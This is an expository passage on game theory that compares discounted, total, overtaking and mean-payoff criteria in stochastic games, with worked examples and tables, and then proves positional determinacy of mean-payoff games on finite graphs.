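Several proofs for stochastic games start by solving a discounted game and then let the discount factor β tend to 1. Discounting and averaging agree closely in that limit, but for a fixed β they can rank two plays in opposite orders. Other ways of scoring a play rank plays differently from both.

### Four alternatives to the average

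Let Sₙ(r) = r₁ + r₂ + ... + rₙ be the running total of a stream of rewards after *n* steps.

- The discounted payoff is (1 − β)·(r₁ + βr₂ + β²r₃ + ...). With the factor 1 − β in front, a constant reward of 1 scores 1 for every β.
- The total payoff is the limit of the running totals. If they have no limit, the total payoff is their limsup or their liminf, depending on the author.
- Overtaking compares two streams without giving either a number. The stream *x* overtakes *y* if liminf (Sₙ(x) − Sₙ(y)) > 0, so that from some step on, the total of *x* is ahead by at least some fixed amount. Economists introduced the idea in the 1960s to compare paths of economic growth.
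- The limsup of single rewards is the largest value that the rewards themselves keep coming arbitrarily close to.

The table scores seven streams. The last of them is the doubling-block stream of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, and so on.

| Stream | Discounted, β = 0.9 | Discounted, β = 0.99 | Total | Overtakes all zeros? | Limsup of rewards | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0, ... | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | yes | 0 | 0 |
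| 0, 1, 1, 1, ... | 0.9 | 0.99 | ∞ | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, ... | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, ... | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, ... | 0.053 | 0.005 | limsup 1, liminf 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 1 at steps 1, 10, 100, ..., otherwise 0 | 0.139 | 0.023 | ∞ | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Doubling blocks | 0.520 | 0.499 | ∞ | yes | 1 | 2/3 |

The first stream pays 10 now, and the second pays 1 at every later step. Their discounted payoffs are 10(1 − β) and β, so a player prefers the second stream only if β is above 10/11. As Thuijsman notes, discounting by β corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − β)/β. At β = 10/11 the rate is 10%, and 10 today is worth as much as 1 a year forever, starting next year. Overtaking uses no interest rate and compares the running totals, which are 10 and n − 1 after n steps. These are equal after eleven steps, and the second stream is ahead from the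 twelfth step on.

The streams 1, 0, 0, ... and 0, 0, 0, ... have the same mean payoff, but the first has a higher total, overtakes the second and has a higher discounted payoff for every β. Moving the 1 from step 1 to step 2 lowers the discounted payoff but leaves the total unchanged, and neither the original stream nor the delayed one overtakes the other. Under overtaking, every unit of reward therefore counts, but a finite delay carries no penalty.

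The overtaking criterion does not rank every pair of reward sequences. For example, the running totals of 1, −1, 1, −1, ... are 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., while those of 1/2, 0, 0, ... are always 1/2, so the sequence with the higher total changes at every step. The limsup of the individual rewards ranks every pair but ignores how often a reward occurs, so a reward of 1 at steps 1, 10, 100, ... and 0 elsewhere has the same value as a reward of 1 at every step.

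### Averaging as the limit of patience

A player with β close to 1 is patient, because a reward loses little of its weight if it arrives later. To see how patience leads to averaging, we can write the discounted payoff in terms of the running averages Aₙ:

discounted payoff = Σ (1 − β)²·n·βⁿ⁻¹·Aₙ(r), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, ....

The weights (1 − β)²·n·βⁿ⁻¹ add up to 1, so the discounted payoff is itself an average of the running averages. As β tends to 1, the weight of any fixed number of early terms tends to 0. With β = 0.999, the first 100 running averages have a combined weight of less than 0.5%. For a bounded stream, this gives

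liminf Aₙ ≤ liminf (discounted payoff) ≤ limsup (discounted payoff) ≤ limsup Aₙ,

where the two in the middle are taken as β tends to 1. If the running averages converge, the discounted payoffs converge to the same number.

The gap between the outer terms can be much wider than the gap between the inner ones. The running averages of the doubling-block stream keep swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. Its discounted payoff, (β − β² + β⁴ − β⁸ + ...)/β, also has no limit as β tends to 1, but it swings only between about 0.497 and 0.503. Discounting reduces the weight of later payoffs gradually, so several blocks of ones and zeros always count at once and nearly cancel. If the *k*-th block instead has length k!, a single block can carry almost all the weight, and the discounted payoffs come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

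In 1914 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved the converse, that if the rewards are bounded and the discounted payoffs tend to *L* as β tends to 1, then the running averages also tend to *L*. Their theorem is called Tauberian, after Alfred Tauber, because it gives an extra condition under which we can deduce that a sequence converges from the convergence of a smoother average. So for a bounded stream, either both limits exist and are equal, or neither exists.

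Jovan Karamata found a short proof in 1930. If the discounted payoff tends to *L* as β tends to 1, it also does so with β², β³ and so on as the discount factor. By combining these limits, we can replace the weights βⁿ⁻¹ with βⁿ⁻¹·p(βⁿ⁻¹) for any polynomial *p*. The sum, still multiplied by 1 − β, then tends to *L* times the integral of *p* from 0 to 1. The plain average over the first *N* steps uses weights that are constant up to step *N* and 0 afterwards. Polynomials can approximate this cut-off closely enough that, for bounded rewards, the resulting error in the average is as small as we like.

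The theorem holds if the rewards are bounded below or bounded above, but it can fail otherwise. For the rewards 1, −2, 3, −4, ..., the discounted payoff is (1 − β)/(1 + β)², which tends to 0 as β tends to 1, while the running averages alternate between values near 1/2 and −1/2 and so have no limit.

### From streams to games

In a game, the players may change their strategies whenever β changes, so results about a fixed stream don't show whether the values converge as β approaches 1. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that they do in every finite stochastic game. As Renault explains, finitely many polynomial inequalities can express that given strategies are optimal for a given discount factor and that a given number is the value. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg, we can eliminate the strategies, and the remaining relation between value and discount factor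 is still a finite combination of polynomial inequalities. Close to β = 1, a bounded function of this kind is a power series in (1 − β)^(1/m) for some whole number *m*, so it converges.

In the game with two doors, the discounted value is 1/(1 + √(1 − β)). It converges slowly to 1 as β approaches 1: it is 0.83 for β = 0.96, 0.91 for β = 0.99 and 0.99 for β = 0.9999. With one decision maker, the value is a ratio of two polynomials in β once β is close enough to 1, so no roots appear.

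The values of the *n*-step games have the same limit as the discounted values. To prove this, Renault compares the *n*-step value with the discounted value for β = 1 − 1/n. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 steps multiplies the difference between the two by at most n/(n + 1) and adds at most the change in the discounted value. By Bewley and Kohlberg's series, these changes have a finite sum, so the difference tends to 0. For the two doors, the *n*-step values begin 0.5, 0.571, 0.618 and also tend to 1.

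With infinitely many states, the two limits can differ even for one player. Suppose a player starts at the foot of an infinite ladder and gets 0 for each step up. The player may turn round once, and then gets 1 for each step down and 0 forever after reaching the foot.

- Over an even number of steps *n*, the best plan is to climb for n/2 steps and come down for n/2. The average is 1/2.
- A discounting player who climbs for *k* steps gets βᵏ − β²ᵏ, which is at most 1/4. For β close to 1, the player can nearly reach 1/4 by turning round when βᵏ is about 1/2.
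- The mean payoff of every play is 0, since the player either climbs forever or ends up at the foot.

Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin proved in 1992 that, with one decision maker, the discounted values converge uniformly over the starting states exactly when the *n*-step values do, and that the limits are then the same, as *Recursive games* (2015) states the theorem. Convergence on the ladder is not uniform, because a player on the way down at height *h* earns an average of 1 over the next *h* steps, however large *h* is, but the limit for that state is 0.

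*A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015) extends the equivalence to two players, and *On Uniform Tauberian Theorems for Dynamic Games* (2014) proves a version for games in continuous time. In general, uniform convergence does not guarantee that a player has a single strategy that is good for all long horizons, but *Recursive games* proves that it does in games where only absorbing states have nonzero payoffs.

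Other weightings of the steps lead to the same value in finite games. *Tauberian theorems for general iterations of operators* (2016) constructs nearly optimal strategies for these weightings. At each step, the player plays as in a discounted game where 1 − β is the current step's share of the remaining weight. In the Big Match with *k* equally weighted days left, that share is 1/k, so the player predicts 1 with probability 1/(k + 1), which is exactly optimal for a game of known length.

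### Games whose values never settle

Bewley and Kohlberg's argument uses the fact that the number of moves is finite. Vigeral (2013), in *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value*, constructed a four-state game in which neither the discounted nor the *n*-step values converge. The players choose numbers from an interval, and the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with these choices. With suitable rewards, player 1 can secure an average of 1 over 100 steps, 10,000 steps, 1,000,000 steps and so on, while player 2 can hold player 1 to −1 over 1,000 steps, 100,000 steps and so on.

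The construction starts from a finite game with a good state, where Player 1 earns 1 per step, and a bad state, where Player 1 earns −1. In both states each player can stay or quit. If exactly one player quits, play moves to the other state. If both quit, the current reward becomes permanent with probability *p* in the good state and *q* in the bad state, and otherwise play continues in the same state. Patient players quit with a small probability, roughly √((1 − β)/p) in the good state and √((1 − β)/q) in the bad one. A smaller *p* therefore makes play leave the good state sooner, and the limit value is (√p − √q)/(√p + √q). This is 1/3 for p = 1 and q = 1/4, and −1/3 for p = 1/4 and q = 1.

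In the finite game, *p* and *q* are fixed. Vigeral lets them vary with the players' choices, so that the ratio *p*/*q* oscillates more and more slowly as the probability of quitting approaches 0. More patient players quit less often, so as patience increases, the ratio keeps oscillating and so does the value. The rewards stay the same. A small change in the transition probabilities can change the value a lot over a long game, whereas a small change in the rewards changes it only a little.

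Even with finitely many states and moves, the discounted values of a game may not converge if the players cannot see the state. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, gave an example of this with seven states and two moves per player, in which both players observe all moves and the same signals about the state. The example refuted Jean-François Mertens's 1980s conjecture that every finite zero-sum repeated game has a limit value.

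### Blackwell optimality

A pair of strategies is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. Finite games with perfect information, including those with a single decision maker, always have a Blackwell optimal pair of positional strategies.

Blackwell-optimal strategies are also optimal for the mean payoff, by the argument used for Gillette's games with perfect information. For fixed positional strategies, the discounted payoff tends to the mean payoff as β tends to 1, so a switch that helped a player under the mean payoff would also help under the discounted payoff for every β close enough to 1.

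A strategy that is optimal for the mean payoff need not be Blackwell optimal. If a player can either collect 1 once or wait and receive 0, the mean payoff is 0 either way, but only collecting immediately is Blackwell optimal.

When both players move at once, there may be no Blackwell-optimal pair. In the game with two doors, player 1's optimal probability of choosing door B is √(1 − β)/(1 + √(1 − β)), which is different for every β. Blackwell optimality also does not carry over to finite horizons. The owner of the machine that breaks down should use slow repair in the last step and fast repair earlier, so no positional policy is best for every long horizon.

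Let V(working) and V(broken) be the machine's expected discounted sums of rewards from each state. Fast repair is better when β·(V(working) − V(broken)) > 12. Under fast repair, V(working) − V(broken) = 18/(1 + 0.2β), so the condition becomes 18β > 12 + 2.4β, or β > 10/13 ≈ 0.77. Every owner with a β above this threshold chooses the same policy as an owner who maximises the average.

Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, asked how close to 1 the discount factor must be in general. They also considered criteria between the two extremes. For a positional policy, the discounted sum from state *s* has the expansion

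g(s)/(1 − β) + h(s) + c₁(s)·(1 − β) + c₂(s)·(1 − β)² + ....

The mean payoff depends only on the gain *g*. A finer criterion, *d*-sensitive optimality, compares strategies by *g*, then by the bias *h* to break ties, and so on up to the coefficient of (1 − β)ᵈ. Setting d = −1 gives mean-payoff optimality, and d = 0 gives bias optimality. In a game with *n* states, d = n − 2 is enough for Blackwell optimality. If the game has no chance moves and the rewards are integers of moderate size, a *d* of order √n is enough.

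The thresholds can be bounded because the difference between the payoffs of two policies is a ratio of polynomials in β, so which policy is better can change only at a root of the numerator. If the numerator has integer coefficients, and both its degree and its coefficients are limited, its roots other than 1 cannot be too close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) obtains smaller polynomials by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. It also corrects one of the 2025 bounds, which relied on a number theory theorem whose published statement omits a necessary condition.

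The table shows what these root bounds give for a deterministic game with 50 states and integer rewards between −10 and 10. Each entry is a value of 1/(1 − β) that is sure to be large enough. This quantity is roughly the number of steps a player looks ahead.

| | Mean-payoff optimal | Blackwell optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Gaubert and colleagues | 39 million | 2.4 × 10³¹ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 830,000 | 10¹⁶ |

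For very large games without chance, both papers use another method to get a better Blackwell bound, which grows roughly exponentially in √n rather than in *n*.

Some games with chance do need a discount factor very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one that works like a lottery. At each step, the player can do nothing and receive 0, or pay 1 for a ticket. A ticket wins only if five independent draws succeed, each with probability 1/10, and a winner earns 1 per step forever. A failed draw returns the player to the start. An infinitely patient player keeps buying tickets, because winning takes 100,000 tickets on average, which is a finite cost, and the prize never ends. A discounting player buys only if β is above about 0.99999. Each additional draw makes the necessary 1 − β ten times smaller. The general upper bound grows at the same rate with the number of draws, so only its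 remaining factor could be improved.

The thresholds matter for computation because any method for discounted games also solves mean-payoff games once β is close enough to 1. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) uses Blackwell-optimal strategies to make this connection.

### Total payoff and the bad match

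The total payoff can distinguish plays that have the same mean payoff. Thuijsman and Vrieze (1987), in *The Bad Match; A Total Reward Stochastic Game*, start from the payoff sequence 2, −2, 2, −2, .... Its mean payoff is 0, as is that of −2, 2, −2, 2, .... But the running total of the first sequence alternates between 2 and 0, while that of the second alternates between −2 and 0. They therefore take the liminf of the averages of the running totals, which is 1 for the first sequence and −1 for the second.

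This total is useful only if the mean payoff is 0, because otherwise it is infinite. If the gain of a policy is the same from every state, we can subtract it from all rewards and compare the resulting totals. For the machine with fast repair, subtracting 7 per step gives totals of 2.5 from the working state and −12.5 from the broken one, which are the biases of those states. Thuijsman shows that, for any fixed pair of strategies, the discounted sum is at least the total payoff in the limit as β tends to 1. The proof uses the same rearrangement that expresses discounted payoffs as averages of running averages.

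Thuijsman and Vrieze compute the expected rewards first and then add and average them. Neyman pointed out to them that reversing the order would give strange results. If a fair coin decides at every step whether a player wins or loses 1, the expected running total is always 0, but in almost every play the averages of the running totals have liminf −∞.

A game whose mean payoff has value 0 may have no value for the total payoff. One example is the Big Match with 1/2 subtracted from every payoff, which has mean-payoff value 0. Player 1 has no optimal strategy in this game, so player 2 can answer each strategy with one that makes the long-run average negative and the total −∞. Player 1 can therefore guarantee only −∞. The best player 2 can guarantee is a total of at most 0, by tossing a coin every day. Since these guarantees differ, the game has no value for the total payoff.

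Thuijsman and Vrieze therefore concentrated on games in which the average payoff has value 0 and both players have optimal stationary strategies for it. Even in these games, a player may need to remember the opponent's choices to do well under the total payoff. Their example is the "bad match", in which each round takes two steps. Player 2 chooses left or right, and player 1 simultaneously chooses to continue or stop.

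| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 continues | −2 now, +2 in the next step, then a new round | +2 now, −2 in the next step, then a new round |
| Player 1 stops | +1 once, then 0 forever | −1 once, then 0 forever |

Every play has mean payoff 0, so every strategy is optimal under the mean payoff. Under the total payoff, player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by tossing a coin in each round. If player 1 ignores player 2's past choices, player 1 can guarantee no more than −1. If player 1 never stops, player 2 always chooses left, the running totals are −2, 0, −2, 0, ..., and their average is −1. If player 1 may stop, player 2 chooses right until the remaining chance of stopping is negligible and then switches to left. Player 1 then loses 1 in either case, up to an arbitrarily small error.

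Player 1 does much better with the strategy that Blackwell and Ferguson found for the Big Match. It uses the same formula for the probability of stopping, but *k* is how many more times player 2 has chosen right than left. This guarantees a total of at least −1/(N + 1). With N = 9, for example, a player who is sure to stop eventually does so against left with probability at least 0.45 and so gets at least 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. If player 1 never stops, *k* has always stayed above −N, and the averages of the running totals have a liminf of at least 0. The value of the bad match is therefore 0, but no strategy of player 1 guarantees exactly 0.

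The resemblance to the Big Match arises because we can turn any total-payoff game into a mean-payoff game by adding the history to the state and paying the running total at every step. The average of these payments is the total payoff of the original game. The new game has infinitely many states and its rewards may be unbounded, so Mertens and Neyman's theorem does not apply to it directly.

### Averaging as a model of patience

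The main argument for averaging is that it doesn't require choosing a discount factor or a horizon. By Mertens and Neyman's theorem, patient players in a finite zero-sum game can play nearly optimally without knowing how patient they or their opponents are. The machine has a gain of 7, and its discounted payoff at β = 0.99 is 7.03 when it is working and 6.87 when it is broken.

The main argument against the mean payoff is that it ignores amounts that every discounting player cares about. Every discounting player prefers 1, 0, 0, ... to all zeros, however close the discount factor β is to 1, but both streams have a mean payoff of 0. An averaging player also accepts delays of any length. A stream that pays nothing for 10,000 steps and then 1 forever has a mean payoff of 1, but with β = 0.999 it is worth only about 0.00005.

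Such delays can add up until the player earns nothing. In Maitra's example, where stopping in state *k* earns 1 − 1/k per step forever, a player who discounts by β should move on as long as β > 1 − 1/k². With β = 0.9999 this means stopping in state 100, for a discounted payoff of 0.98. As β tends to 1, the payoff tends to 1 and the stopping state tends to infinity, so the limit of these optimal strategies is to move on forever, which earns nothing. The mismatch is worse on the ladder, where a player can average 1/2 over any finite even horizon and earn a discounted payoff of nearly 1/4 when β is close to 1, but every play has mean payoff 0.

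Defenders of averaging can reply that both examples need infinitely many states. In a finite game with perfect information, averaging and sufficiently patient discounting share optimal strategies, and the normalized discounted values converge to the mean-payoff value as β approaches 1. But the patience required can vary widely between games. β must exceed 0.77 for the machine and 0.99999 for the lottery. If each draw takes a day, an averaging player buys lottery tickets that are worthwhile only at an interest rate below about 0.4% a year.

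Total payoff and overtaking restore the sensitivity to early rewards that the mean payoff lacks, but totals may be infinite and overtaking leaves some streams unranked. Another compromise, which Thuijsman credits to Krass and colleagues and to Filar and Vrieze, is to score a play by a weighted sum of its discounted payoff and its average. Early rewards and the distant future then both affect the score, but the player again has to choose a discount factor, as well as the weights.

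## Mean-payoff games on finite graphs

Mean-payoff functions are best behaved in finite games with perfect information, and the simplest of these games have no chance moves. In a mean-payoff game, Max and Min move a token around a finite directed graph, each choosing the outgoing edge at their own vertices. Each edge has a number called its weight, which Min pays Max whenever the token crosses that edge. Max's score is the mean payoff of these weights. Below, *n* is the number of vertices, and *W* is the largest absolute value of a weight.

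### A game with three vertices

Max owns the vertices *a* and *c*, and Min owns *b*.

| Vertex | Owner | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|
| a | Max | to a, weight 0; to b, weight 5 |
| b | Min | to a, weight −1; to c, weight −3 |
| c | Max | to c, weight 1; to a, weight −4 |

If both players use positional strategies, the token ends up going round one cycle forever, and the score is the average weight of that cycle. The graph has four simple cycles, which are cycles that pass through no vertex twice. The loop at *a* averages 0, the loop at *c* averages 1, the cycle a → b → a averages (5 − 1)/2 = 2, and the cycle a → b → c → a averages (5 − 3 − 4)/3 = −2/3. Starting from *a*, the scores are:

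| Max's strategy | Min moves from b to a | Min moves from b to c |
|---|---|---|
| a to b, c to c | 2 | 1 |
| a to b, c to a | 2 | −2/3 |
| a to a (any move at c) | 0 | 0 |

Max can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by moving to *b* and looping at *c*, and Min can keep it to at most 1 by moving to *c*. The same two strategies give 1 from *b* and from *c*, so all three vertices have value 1.

The table covers only positional strategies. To show that memory doesn't help, we can use biases, as for a single decision maker. We set h(a) = 0, h(b) = −4 and h(c) = 0, and give each edge from *u* to *v* with weight *w* the adjusted weight w − 1 + h(v) − h(u), where 1 is the value of the game.

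| Edge | a to a | a to b | b to a | b to c | c to c | c to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted weight | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

None of Max's edges has a positive adjusted weight, so if Min always moves to *c*, the adjusted weights add up to at most 0, whatever Max does. The biases cancel except at the first and last vertices, so Max collects at most *N* + 4 in *N* steps. Similarly, if Max moves from *a* to *b* and loops at *c*, Max collects at least *N* − 4, whatever Min does. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) gives the general form of these equations, which always have a solution, even if the vertices have different values.

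The vertices can have different values, for instance if the loop at *c* has payoff 3 instead of 1. Min then moves from *b* back to *a*, conceding 2 per step rather than 3. So *a* and *b* have value 2 and *c* has value 3. Max cannot get from *a* to *c* because the only path goes through *b*, which Min controls.

A best response to an optimal strategy need not be optimal. Suppose Min can loop at a vertex for 0 or move for 0 to a vertex of Max's, from which two edges lead back, one paying 0 and the other 1. The value is 0, since Min can always loop, and either edge is optimal for Max. If Max always uses the edge paying 0, then always leaving the loop is a best response for Min. But it isn't an optimal strategy, because Max can average 1/2 against it by using the other edge.

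### The theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved in 1979 that every mean-payoff game on a finite graph, like the three-vertex game, is positionally determined. This means that each starting vertex has a value *v*, Max has a positional strategy that secures at least *v*, and Min has one that concedes at most *v*. The result is also a special case of the theorem on perfect information whose proof Liggett and Lippman completed in 1969, but Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's proof uses only the cycles of the graph, without chance or discounting.

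Their proof uses a second, finite game on the same graph. The players move the token as before, but they stop as soon as it returns to a vertex it has already visited. Max's payoff is the average weight of the cycle this closes, ignoring the path that led to it. The game lasts at most *n* moves, so we can find its value by writing out the whole game tree and working backwards. In the example, starting from *a*, Max can close the loop at once, for a payoff of 0, or move to *b*. From *b*, Min can close a cycle worth 2 or move to *c*, where Max can close a cycle worth 1 or one worth −2/3. Max would choose 1 at *c*, so Min prefers *c* to the cycle worth 2, and Max prefers *b* to the loop at *a*. The value is 1, the same as in the infinite game.

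Suppose Max has a strategy that secures *v* in the finite game. To use it in the infinite game, Max follows it until a cycle closes, then deletes the cycle from the record and continues as if the token had come straight to its current vertex. The remaining record is always a possible beginning of the finite game, so every cycle that closes has an average of at least *v*.

For example, if the token travels *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*, *a*, *a*, *b*, *a*, Max first deletes the loop at *c* (total 1), then the cycle *a* → *b* → *c* → *a* (total −2), then the loop at *a* (total 0), and then the cycle *a* → *b* → *a* (total 4). These totals add up to 3, the sum of the seven weights.

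After N steps, the record contains at most n − 1 edges, since a longer path would visit some vertex twice. All other edges belong to deleted cycles with an average of at least v. Max has collected at least vN − 2(n − 1)W, so the running average is at least v − 2(n − 1)W/N. Min can use the same method to keep the running average at or below v + 2(n − 1)W/N. Both bounds tend to v as N grows, so the infinite game has the same value as the finite one.

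Next, we show that a player can make the same choice on every visit to a vertex. We pick a vertex *z* and change the finite game so that, when the token first reaches *z*, the players forget everything that happened and start a new finite game from there. This reset does not change the value.

Suppose Max has a strategy that secures *v* in the original finite game. If some play under this strategy reaches *z* before a cycle closes, then the corresponding strategy in the infinite game still secures *v* from *z* on. The mean payoff does not depend on the moves before *z*, so the infinite and finite games that start at *z* both have a value of at least *v*. In the game with the reset, Max can follow the old strategy as far as *z* and then switch to an optimal strategy from *z*, so the reset does not lower the value. The same argument for Min shows that it does not raise the value either.

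**Removing spare edges.** Let *z* be a vertex where Max chooses among several outgoing edges. In the game with the reset, Max makes this choice at most once, because a return to *z* ends the game. The moves before *z* do not count, so Max can fix the choice in advance, and deleting the other edges does not change the value of this game. By the previous step, applied to the smaller graph, the finite game without the reset also keeps its value.

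We can repeat this until each of Max's vertices has one edge left. In the example, after a reset at *c*, the edge from *c* to itself is worth 1 and the edge to *a* is worth at most 0, so we delete the edge to *a*. At *a*, the loop is worth 0 and the edge to *b* is worth 1, so we delete the loop. Max then has no choices left, and the remaining edges at Max's vertices form an optimal positional strategy. This strategy also secures the value in the infinite game, because Max's moves don't depend on the record and so don't change when cycles are deleted from it. The same procedure on the original graph gives Min's strategy.

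In Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's version, the players alternate, and both may move from the same position. A cycle therefore closes only when a position repeats with the same player to move. Without this condition, the finite game can require memory, and they give an example where the receiving player can secure 1/3 with memory but at most 0 without it. If each vertex has a fixed owner, the condition always holds.

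### Why limsup and liminf agree

The bounds on the running average hold at every step, so Max's optimal strategy guarantees at least *v* even under the liminf, and Min's keeps the payoff to at most *v* even under the limsup. The same positional strategies are therefore optimal in both versions.

Single plays can still have different scores, but only if at least one player departs from these strategies. For example, if Min always returns from *b* to *a*, Max can alternate between looping at *a* and going round a → b → a in blocks of rapidly increasing length, so the running average repeatedly comes close to both 0 and 2.

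### A proof without the infinite game

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski called their proof roundabout because it uses the infinite game to establish facts about the finite game and vice versa, and they asked for a more direct one. Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov (2004) answered in *Memoryless determinacy of parity and mean payoff games* by proving the positional result for the finite game alone and turning to the infinite game only at the end.

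Given a threshold *t*, Max wins if the cycle that closes has an average of at least *t*. Each vertex is then winning for one of the players. The proof is by induction on the number of edges minus the number of vertices.

If a player has several edges at a vertex from which that player wins, we keep one edge that begins a winning strategy and delete the others. By induction, the smaller game has positional winning strategies. These still work when we restore the deleted edges, because the opponent's strategy never lets the token reach that vertex. If there is no such vertex, players have choices only at vertices where they lose. Björklund and colleagues argue that no edge then connects the two players' winning regions, so every positional strategy is optimal.

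They also combine the strategies for different thresholds into one that is optimal from every starting vertex. At a vertex with value *x*, Max uses a positional strategy that secures *x* from every vertex where this is possible. Under the combined strategy, the token never moves to a vertex of lower value and moves to one of higher value only finitely often.

Björklund and colleagues claimed that their induction works whenever the winner depends only on the cycle, and not on where the token enters it. In *First Cycle Games* (2014), Aminof and Rubin found a counterexample in which Max wins if the cycle has an even number of edges. Min moves from *p* to *q* directly or through an extra vertex, and Max then moves back to *p* directly or through an extra vertex. Starting from *p*, Max wins by copying Min's choice, since the cycle then has two or four edges. Max loses with any fixed choice. This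 game falls under the last case of the induction. Max wins from *p* and Min wins from *q*, but edges connect the two.

The theorem still holds for mean payoff because joining two sequences with averages of at least *t* gives another such sequence, and the same is true of averages below *t*. Even lengths lack this property, since two odd lengths add up to an even one. Aminof and Rubin (2017) show in *First-Cycle Games* that this property, together with independence of the entry point, is enough for positional strategies. It prevents the same stretch of play from splitting entirely into cycles that Max wins and, if we cut it differently, entirely into cycles that Min wins. They also show that every finite cycle game with a given winning rule has positional strategies if and only if the entry point does not matter and resetting the game at a vertex never changes the winner. Their proof does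 not use the infinite game, so it also answers the question from 1979.

Excluding the path before the cycle is essential. In *Lasso Games*, Żyndul (2026) averages over the whole path, including the part before the cycle. Suppose Min moves from a start vertex to *t* or *f* with weight 1, and the next edge leads from either one to *c* with weight −1. At *c*, Max moves to *t* or *f* with weight 0. If Max picks the vertex already visited, the play ends with a total of 0. Otherwise the token must return to *c* for another −1, and the play ends with a total of −1. Max therefore needs to remember Min's choice to secure an average of 0. Żyndul shows that 2ⁿ memory values are always enough in such games and that some games require exponentially many. Deciding whether Max can secure at least 0 is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input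 size.

### Which scoring rules allow positional play

*Games where you can play optimally without any memory* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2005) gives a two-part criterion that characterises all the scoring rules for which both players have optimal positional strategies on every finite graph. A scoring rule here is any ranking of infinite sequences of edge labels, with Max preferring higher-ranked sequences and Min lower-ranked ones.

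The ranking must be *monotone*, which means that the better of two possible futures does not depend on the past. Ranking by the supremum of the running averages is not monotone. After the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, receiving 1 forever (supremum 1) is better than receiving 2 once and then 0 forever (supremum 2/5). After 1, 1, 1, 1, the second future is better, because its supremum is 6/5 and the first's is 1.

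The ranking must also be *selective*, meaning that a player gains nothing by switching between kinds of behaviour. The rule that Max wins by using both of two loops infinitely often is not selective.

To state both conditions exactly, we need regular sets of finite sequences, which are those that a finite automaton can recognise. For such a set *M*, let [M] be the set of infinite sequences whose finite beginnings are all beginnings of sequences in *M*. Write X ⊑ Y if for every sequence in *X* there is one in *Y* that is at least as good, and X ⊏ Y if *Y* contains a sequence better than all those in *X*. The conditions, for all regular sets *M*, *N* and *K*, are:

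- Monotone: if [xM] ⊏ [xN] for some finite sequence *x*, then [yM] ⊑ [yN] for every finite sequence *y*.
- Selective: [x(M ∪ N)\*K] ⊑ [xM\*] ∪ [xN\*] ∪ [xK] for every finite sequence *x*, where the star stands for any number of repetitions.

Both players have optimal positional strategies on all finite graphs exactly when the ranking and its reverse satisfy both conditions.

A corollary is more useful in practice. If each player has an optimal positional strategy in every game where that player controls all the vertices, then both players have such strategies in every two-player game. For mean payoff, when Max controls every vertex, Max can play optimally by going to the simple cycle with the highest average and staying there. No play does better, because every finite prefix of a play consists of simple cycles and at most n − 1 other edges. When Min controls every vertex, the same argument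 works with the lowest average. This proves the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, and the proof also works for the liminf, although the liminf is not submixing.

The proof of the criterion shows why a positional strategy is enough against an opponent with memory. It divides Max's edges at some vertex *t* into two groups, A and B, and considers the two smaller games in which Max has only one of the groups. By induction, both games have optimal positional strategies. Monotonicity implies that one group, say A, offers futures at least as good as the other's, whatever happened before. Max always uses the optimal strategy from the game with A. Min remembers one bit, the group Max last used at *t*, and plays the optimal strategy from that group's game. Because the ranking is selective, Max gains nothing by switching between the groups, so Min's replies hold Max to the value of the game with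 A alone.

### Where the theorem fails on infinite graphs

Suppose Max controls a single vertex with infinitely many loops, one of weight −1/*k* for each *k* = 1, 2, 3, .... With a positional strategy, Max repeats one loop forever and gets a mean payoff of −1/*k* for some fixed *k*. If Max instead takes the loop of weight −1/*k* at step *k*, the total after *N* steps is −(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*). Its size grows only like the logarithm of *N*, so the running average tends to 0. The value is therefore 0, and Max can attain it, but only with infinite memory. A strategy with finite memory uses only finitely many loops, so the average stays below some negative number. Randomising in the same way at every step does not help, because the expected weight is then a fixed negative number.

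The failure also occurs when no vertex has more than two outgoing edges. Suppose Max climbs a ladder from vertex *r*, at a weight of −1 per step. At every height *k*, Max can leave the ladder by a private path of *k* edges back to *r*, one with weight 0 and the others with weight 1. The round trip totals −1 over 2k steps. A positional strategy either always leaves at the same height *k* and averages −1/(2k), or never leaves and averages −1. If Max instead leaves at heights 1, 2, 3, and so on, the total after *m* trips is −m over m(m + 1) steps, so the average tends to 0.

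The proof for finite graphs fails here because the vertex with infinitely many loops has no best cycle, and because on the ladder a play may go on forever without closing a cycle. Ohlmann lists several other proofs, including ones that use discounted games or an algorithm of Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan, and notes that they all need the graph to be finite.

Ohlmann proved that a player who needs a limsup below 0 can play positionally on any graph. The result does not extend to the opponent, who needs a limsup of at least 0 and may need infinite memory to achieve it, as on the ladder.

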